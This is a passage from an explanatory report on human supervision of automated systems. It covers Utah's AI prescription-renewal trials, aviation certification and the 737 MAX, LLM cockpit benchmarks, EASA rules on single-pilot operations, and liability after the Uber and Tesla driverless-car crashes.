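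For the blood thinners, the office proposed that the system ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, planned surgery and painkillers such as ibuprofen, and send any patient who answers yes to a doctor. It also proposed stopping the system from renewing short courses of steroids on its own, and taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and similar drugs off the list. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills. The contract changes described in the office's public answers do not include the rule on medical records or the new screening questions, so it is unclear whether those are in force.

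### The medical board's letter

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state on April 20, 2026, asking it to suspend the trial immediately. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) dates the letter to March, but the letter and the state's reply give the April date. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, had discussed the trial with the board at a meeting in March, which may explain the difference.

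The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board still offered to help the state find safe ways to use AI.

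The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, that the board's role is advisory, and that such letters should come out of public meetings. It also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch and that the agreement included many of their suggestions. The state refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

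That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it does not address the board's main objection, which was to letting the AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. Once phase two begins, the state will need evidence that the AI's own assessment is good enough. The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised the same concern in a letter to the board's chair. It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. The system's questions about symptoms are meant to catch this, but they work only if the patient has noticed the change.

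The complaint about being left out was well founded. Doctronic's own proposal had described the trial as a chance for the state medical board to learn, and promised to share performance results with it. The board's expertise was also useful. Clinical experts had already reviewed the drug list, but the state proposed removing flecainide after members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised parts of the list. Consulting the board before launch could have caught the problem.

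The office and the board have since set up a joint working group that comments on new proposals. The state can consult a professional board about such a trial with or without giving it a veto.

### The federal government stands back

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, including some software. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

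Utah says its agreements concern professional practice and leave the FDA's authority over products and software intact. This division works when a doctor practises medicine and a manufacturer sells a device, but Doctronic's system does not fit neatly on either side because it is software that does part of a doctor's job. If the FDA stays out, Utah's office will be judging both the product and the practitioner. The FDA's restraint does not mean it has found the system safe, and the agency could still decide to step in.

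Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants the systems to meet rigorous standards comparable to those for doctors. A common test would also spare each state from setting its own pass mark.

### After the first year

The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows Doctronic to request one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's public answers allow for up to two extensions. According to those answers, the office must decide on any continuation, and it does not seem to have announced a decision. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9.

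The trial was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, according to the last clear report of its progress. In July, Perrone had written that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. As far as public reports show, a doctor has approved every Doctronic renewal that has reached a pharmacy. So far, the trial has therefore produced evidence only about an AI working under supervision.

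Utah has also approved Legion Health and August AI to renew existing prescriptions, each from its own list of drugs. The lists in the three renewal trials range from about 20 to about 200 drugs. Legion's system must hand a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These dangers can develop quickly in psychiatric patients, some of whom will not mention them unless asked.

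Nolla Health's trial goes further, because its system is allowed to diagnose a condition and start treatment. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports that the company announced its authorisation in October 2026 and will introduce the service in three stages. The system is allowed to treat only mild acne, using approved creams and other skin products. A first diagnosis requires more judgement than a renewal, but a mistake about mild acne will usually do less harm than a wrong renewal of a blood thinner. In a fifth trial, Expect Fitness is allowed to screen symptoms and assign physical therapy exercises. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes this as therapy for women who have recently given birth.

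The state has also begun to require more from applicants. Doctronic's published proposal was 10 pages, but the office now typically expects 20 to 50 and tests a demonstration version itself. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. This suggests that the sandbox is of some use in teaching the state how to regulate AI, though Doctronic's first patients used the service before the state had learned most of these lessons.

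Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic left out injectable drugs at first for safety, but it already hopes to add them, including some for diabetes. The agreement lets the office's director approve changes to the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. Neither the medical board nor the outside evaluators would have to agree.

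## Two pilots in the airliner cockpit

Utah's AI office can let Doctronic stop checking renewals in advance once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in a group of drugs. Aviation regulators demand far stronger evidence before they approve software whose failure could kill everyone on an airliner. Passengers already depend on such software on almost every flight, but none of it is a language model.

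### What the automation does and what it leaves to the crew

Airline pilots usually switch on the autopilot soon after take-off. A flight management computer holds the route they have entered, the autopilot steers the aircraft along it, and an autothrottle adjusts the engines to keep the right speed. For an automatic landing, the aircraft follows two radio beams from the runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. A radio altimeter measures the aircraft's height over the last few metres, and the autopilot uses this to time when to raise the nose. An Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while its two pilots' hands hovered over the controls, according to FLYER.

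The crew chooses the route, sets up the automation, talks to air traffic control and deals with whatever the designers did not foresee. One pilot flies, by hand or through the autopilot, while the other monitors the instruments, works through checklists and points out mistakes. Either can take over if the other collapses. Airliners also carried a flight engineer until that job was automated. European rules still require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

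Garmin's Autoland, a system for smaller aircraft, can take over from the pilot in an emergency. It picks an airport, flies there, makes radio announcements, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops touching the controls for too long.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that a King Air B200 with only two pilots on board lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged. They were conscious and could have switched it off, but they left it on and watched because they were in icy cloud among mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland landed the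 plane safely near Denver. Throughout the approach, it sent air traffic control automated messages falsely stating that the pilot was incapacitated.

This was supervised operation, since two people were ready to take over. It was also only one case. With n = 1, the equation behind the rule of three gives 1 − p = 0.05, so one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from its design and Garmin's earlier tests.

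### One failure in a billion hours

European and American rules require that any failure likely to destroy a large airliner be "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance puts at about once in a billion flight hours. The rules also don't allow a single fault to cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

The figure comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which left one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

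10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Testing alone can't show that a system meets this standard. By the rule of three, it would take

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

without a failure. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft would need 342 years, and any change to the system during that time would weaken the earlier evidence.

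Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a popular workaround, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and the aircraft follows the majority. If each of two versions failed once in 100,000 hours, and they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and confirming that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as the original problem.

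Engineers can use this multiplication for hardware, because they can measure how often a pump or a sensor wears out and can keep its backup physically separate. Software does not wear out. It fails when certain conditions trigger a mistake that has been there from the first day. Regulators therefore ask for evidence about how the developer built critical software, rather than for a measured failure rate.

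The industry's main standard, DO-178C, sets out what that evidence must contain. The developer writes down what the software must do, traces each requirement to the code that carries it out, and traces the code back to the requirements to check that all of it has a purpose. For the most critical software, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This process doesn't prove that the requirements are right, so software can meet the standard and still be unsafe if its requirements rest on wrong assumptions about the crew.

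### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

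MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It could move the stabiliser for about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch. Pulling back on the column stopped other automatic movements of the stabiliser but not MCAS. Boeing's pilot manual did not describe the system.

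Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. That rating allowed the design to depend on a single sensor.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and the crew also saw warnings about speed and altitude. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less firmly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

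Boeing reminded airlines of that procedure, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX keep flying. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. The power then came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

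Much of the early blame fell on Lion Air's mechanics and on the pilots. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases crews had not completely followed procedures. Indonesian investigators did cite errors by the crew and mechanics as well as the plane's design, and American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's report included too little about how the crew had flown. But Boeing's safety case had depended on an ordinary crew responding correctly, amid several alarms, to a system the Lion Air pilots had not been told about.

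In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Airlines received $1.77 billion of this, victims' families received $500 million, and the rest was a penalty. Muilenburg had already lost his job. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. The government later concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement. Boeing agreed to a further deal worth about $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

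MCAS was conventional software that followed a short rule. Investigators could compare the recorded sensor readings with the movements of the tail and see why the aircraft had dived. Engineers then changed the rule so that MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. An LLM would have no such rule for investigators to read or engineers to correct.

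The crashes also weaken the idea that people in the cockpit make automation safe. Each aircraft had two licensed pilots, who had only minutes to work out what a hidden system was doing.

### What a language model lacks

An LLM's behaviour comes from billions of weights that no engineer wrote, so its developer cannot trace a requirement such as "never restart an engine that has been on fire" to the part of the model that carries it out. An inspector also learns almost nothing from tests of code coverage, because producing a single word runs nearly all the code that multiplies the weights, whether the word is right or wrong.

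The difficulty varies between neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues mathematically proved some safety properties of experimental networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. The networks each had five numerical inputs and about 300 artificial neurons. An LLM accepts any text, so nobody can state in advance the right output for every possible input, and developers cannot easily define the conditions under which they have tested it.

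A company could avoid the strictest standard by offering the model only as an adviser. Regulators decide how much evidence to require based on the worst plausible effect of a failure, and bad advice that a pilot will notice has only a minor effect. This is reasonable for looking up a runway length. In an emergency, it relies on the same assumption Boeing made about MCAS, that the crew will spot the error in time. Automation bias makes that less likely.

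### Language models in simulated cockpits

In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues asked 23 volunteer pilots to fly a heavily loaded light aircraft out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a simulator set to 39°C. Some could consult Claude 3 Opus, which could search the aircraft's manuals and other flying material. The others had LISA, a purpose-built system that compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave pilots information without being prompted.

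In the first scenario the engine lost some of its power, and the only safe choice was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with Claude did so, compared with 80% of those with LISA. In the second, the engine worked, but the pilots had to choose the right runway and flap setting and climb over the mountains. Everyone in the LISA group succeeded, compared with 36% of the Claude group. The researchers blame two of the crashes directly on the model's hallucinations.

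The comparison is better evidence of how the systems gave advice than of how much they knew. Claude waited for questions, and a pilot accelerating down a runway will hardly stop to ask a chatbot one. Arnold and colleagues designed LISA themselves and tested it on recreations of known accidents, the kind of event LISA drew on. No group flew without an assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether Claude was worse than no help. The model dates from early 2024. A current one would make up less, but it would still fail in the same way if nobody asked it anything.

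A newer test, *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives models the job of the monitoring pilot in text versions of two light aircraft cockpits. The model can read instruments and set switches while an imaginary colleague flies. The 73 emergency tasks come from the manufacturers' handbooks and include engine fires and landing gear that will not come down. A run counts as a success only if the model reaches every goal without breaking a safety rule. If it turns the power back on while something is still burning, the run fails even if the model later puts the fire out.

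Twelve models tried each task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its runs and breaking a safety rule in fewer than 3%. In most failures across all the models, the model dealt with the main problem but left another item on the procedure undone. Some failures were more alarming. One model read a warning of an electrical fire, decided that it was probably left over from a fire that had gone out, and carried on.

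These scores probably understate what a good system could do. Yuan and colleagues did not give the models the emergency checklists that real pilots have in the cockpit, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. No human pilots took the test, so nobody knows what a good score is. On the other hand, the models did not have to deal with turbulence, frightened passengers or a loss of altitude.

The models' inconsistency matters more for certification. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. Models often left out a step they had carried out in another run of the same task, so passing a test once did not show that a model would pass it again.

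The models also shared some mistakes. In four types of emergency, at least three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined gave the same kind of reason for departing from the handbook. These reasons were sensible in general but wrong for the particular aircraft. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on these tasks and 80% on a comparison set. Butler and Finelli saw the same problem of shared mistakes in software written by separate teams. If a second LLM checks the first, it may make the same plausible mistake, because both learned from much the same text.

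Language models are less suited to steering an aircraft. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 41 models could predict the next position and attitude of light aircraft from recorded flights. A specialised forecasting program had an average error of about 7 on the benchmark's scale, while the LLMs chosen for a closer comparison had errors of 11 to 14. The gap was widest in the climb and the approach, where height, speed and flap settings change together. The paper suggests having the LLM interpret instructions and leaving the flying to conventional software, which seems sensible even though most of the models tested are old.

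Small drones already work roughly like this. In August 2026, language models commanded real drones inside a netted cage, and 25 of 27 trials succeeded, according to *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026). Software limited the drones' height and speed, and a human pilot could override the models. Anthropic reports that across 15 models tested on drone tasks, newer ones have got steadily further, and by mid-2026 the best came close to a realistic human-made baseline on four of five tasks. Caged trials are a good way to learn because a drone can crash without hurting anyone, but that difference also makes them a poor guide to airliners.

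Tests with professional pilots in the air have begun too. Stanford University and the US Air Force tested an iPad assistant that searches manuals and returns guidance within seconds. Twenty-four test pilots flew a Learjet through two emergency scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. Beach (2026) reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that the researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026.

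A safer way to collect evidence would be to run a model on ordinary flights with two pilots, record its advice without showing it to the crew, and compare it with what they did. This would take far too long to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but it could reveal common errors before any pilot relied on the advice.

### Europe's rules for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and the two may share decisions. Level 3 is advanced automation, which can include systems that act without human oversight. The levels correspond roughly to assistance, supervised operation and unattended operation, although a Level 3 system may still have a supervisor.

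In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI. They cover only the first two levels and set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation.

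EASA is also preparing for more independent systems. In June 2026 it extended its concept paper to Level 3, noting that in some new kinds of operation the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present". The paper sets out EASA's thinking ahead of formal rules and does not permit anyone to fly an airliner that way. The cockpit software among the finalists in EASA's September competition was much more modest. It helps crews organise information and compare options, and its Spanish developer, Kairós, stresses that the pilot still decides.

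### One pilot awake, one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA for a smaller step that doesn't involve a language model. During the cruise on long flights, one pilot would fly alone while the other slept. This arrangement, called extended minimum crew operations, could reduce the number of pilots a long flight needs. EASA commissioned a study led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether the arrangement would be as safe as having both pilots on duty.

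In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, and concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The difficulties they describe show what the second pilot does.

A second pilot can notice that a colleague is unwell. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacity. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacity. A camera can measure how often someone blinks, but a co-pilot can also notice sweating or a strange command and ask about it. Inactivity is a weak clue during cruise on autopilot, because a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time.

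The report puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacity among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, presumably per flight hour. That is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic technical failure. If the two pilots' risks are independent, the chance that both become incapacitated in the same hour is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or one in a trillion. The real chance is higher, since smoke in the cockpit, for example, may affect both, but a second pilot still gives a great deal of protection.

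A sleeping pilot provides less backup. Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking, and in a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet people have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on a mask. The pilot on duty may also struggle to stay awake. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots need one about every two hours and the planned solo period was up to two and a half hours.

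The second pilot also catches mistakes. When a passenger fell ill in one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The error was discovered only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The researchers found no technology that could replace this kind of check in general.

An LLM might be better suited to that job than an autopilot, because it can read a weather report and ask why the pilot has rejected the nearest airport. But it would have to detect important errors without distracting the pilot with false alarms, and the shared misconceptions in *AeroCopilotBench* suggest that it could also persuade a pilot to abandon the correct procedure.

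The study did not prove that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. Its experiments were small. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, although in that test the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit. The manufacturers withheld details of the new systems they had in mind, so the researchers could judge only existing cockpits. Long-haul crews already let one pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes.

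EASA has since paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants to see first, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and recognise security threats. The United States has moved in the same direction for some smaller jets. Comoglio (2026) reported in September, in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*, that the FAA had ended a 40-year-old exemption covering about 1,250 aircraft.

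### The fight over the second seat

Pilots' unions want the pause to become permanent. The American union ALPA and the international federation IFALPA lead a campaign, Safety Starts with 2, for at least two pilots in the cockpit throughout every flight. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign, bringing in unions of cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers, as it announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

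Their main argument, which matches the European study, is that two pilots check each other, share the work in an emergency and can replace each other. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* adds that a first officer learns to be a captain by sitting next to one. This is a serious point, because a captain who had spent much of their early career alone at night over an ocean would have seen fewer good decisions by other pilots. The campaign also makes an argument about jobs, warning that airlines will go on to cut cabin crew and ground staff.

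IFALPA tells governments that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. That claim is stronger than the evidence, because the study found only that existing technology had not been shown to do this. A future system might do it, and the unions would then need a different argument for their position.

The unions say the real motive is money. Manufacturers do hope to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on how long pilots may work. Relaxing those limits could leave the remaining pilots more tired than before.

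Fatigue is one of the best arguments for more automation, because computers do not get tired. In a 2026 survey of some 7,200 European pilots, more than three quarters said they had nodded off for a few seconds on duty in the previous four weeks, according to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, commissioned the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true share is half as large, the second pilot is a less reliable safeguard than the campaign implies. But the finding hardly supports leaving one of these pilots alone for two and a half hours.

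Both pilots can also become incapacitated at the same time. In 2005, a Helios Airways 737 did not pressurise after take-off from Cyprus. Both pilots lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on by autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board. A system like Autoland might have saved them, and it could be added without removing either pilot.

The hardest cases for the unions are deliberate acts, in which the second pilot may be the threat. On September 30, 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly stabbed the captain. The jet fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, according to Payne and Plucinska (2026) in *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*. Passengers intervened, and all 182 people on board survived an emergency landing in Saudi Arabia, according to Metz, Yamat and Marcelo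 (2026) in *In-flight attack on FlyDubai pilot puts aviation security measures under fresh scrutiny*.

However, a lone pilot with the same intention would have met no resistance inside the cockpit. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight waited until the captain stepped out, locked the reinforced door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Deliberate crashes are therefore a reason to keep two people in the cockpit, or to have automation that can overrule a pilot, rather than give one pilot full control.

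Automation of that kind would have to distinguish an attack from an emergency. After a sudden loss of pressure, a good pilot also dives steeply, and a system that blocked the dive could kill everyone on board. MCAS overrode four pilots because it relied on one faulty sensor, and Autoland reported that two conscious pilots were incapacitated. An LLM could use more information about the situation, including what the pilots were saying to each other. But it would need the authority to take the controls from them, and the one-in-a-billion standard applies to systems with that authority.

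## Driverless cars, with and without a person at the wheel

Driving is dangerous, but machines now do it unattended on a large scale. In several American cities, people can order a taxi with nobody at the wheel, whereas no airline carries passengers without a pilot. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune.

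A self-driving car's software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into steering and braking. A chatbot does different work, so a good safety record on the road can't be used to estimate how often an LLM gets a dose or a deadline wrong. Lessons about who is blamed when a person supervises the machine, and how much evidence is needed to remove that person, may still apply to LLMs.

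### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

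| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
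| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

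The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. When it ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the crash. For that situation, Uber had designed the car to sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

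The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its own system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre that re-created the crash with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

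Uber had removed a human safeguard too. Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again 1 second before it. Records from a streaming service show that her phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

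The agency named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Even so, it had caught 18 of them using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

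The NTSB also cites research showing that people are less likely to notice a machine's failures when those failures are rare. A doctor supervising a model may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors as its error rate falls.

### One conviction

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to charge the company. In a letter of March 4, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" but gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to guess at them. Morgan, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, thinks it unlikely that Uber's designers or other test staff committed a crime. Stamp (2024), in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, argues that the company itself was guilty of negligent homicide and that Arizona's courts and legislators have consistently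 supported punishing corporations.

Uber could have answered that it had trained its operator and forbidden her to use a phone. It had also caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. But Uber knew from those cases that operators broke the rule, and it still let them work alone and rarely checked on them. A jury might have decided for or against Uber, but no jury heard the case because of Polk's letter.

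Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. They also said that a crash was inevitable with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had only one job to do.

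Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Meyer, 2019), but only the person in the driver's seat was convicted of a crime.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) finds this pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early headlines blamed the operators, whose control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank.

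She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and people blamed its maker. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the public heard about them.

Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, though she wrote before the NTSB's final report. Both the early reaction and the backup driver's later sentence fit her account. Within days of the crash, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

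Limited control is harder to show. Vasquez could have taken over by touching the brake, and nothing blocked her view. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, though she would have had 2 to 4 seconds if she had been watching. But Uber had asked her to sit alone at night and watch software that nearly always worked, and the NTSB itself says people are very poor at this task. A critic at Visual Expert is surprised that the agency accepted the research on this and still named her inattention as the probable cause.

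So Elish's term accurately describes who bore the consequences of the crash. It does not show that Vasquez was blameless, because a person can be at fault and also shield a company that was at fault. In general, it seems fair to ask whether a supervisor had the time and information to catch the error. The lawyers in *Mata* had both, with weeks to look up six cases, but a doctor who approves hundreds of renewals in an afternoon might have neither. Unlike Vasquez, doctors who merely lend their names to Doctronic's renewals face very few consequences, because Utah has promised not to discipline them.

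### A jury divides the blame

A Florida jury had to weigh a driver's fault against Tesla's. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver's constant attention. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car struck a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

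In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver who sued had been drinking. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. A patient harmed by a doctor's careless use of AI would also be a third party, so *Benavides* is the closer parallel for medicine.

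The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla's engineers had made these design choices years earlier, so jurors could judge them without knowing how the software had processed its camera images just before the crash.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

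Business groups make the fullest case for Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also warn that cars that brake for obstacles outside their lane would brake for threats that aren't there, and that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from adding safety technology.

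The accelerator is a strong point in Tesla's favour. Phantom braking, when a car brakes for no reason, is also dangerous, and Uber limited its cars' automatic braking to avoid it. But the risk of phantom braking is not an argument against a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road.

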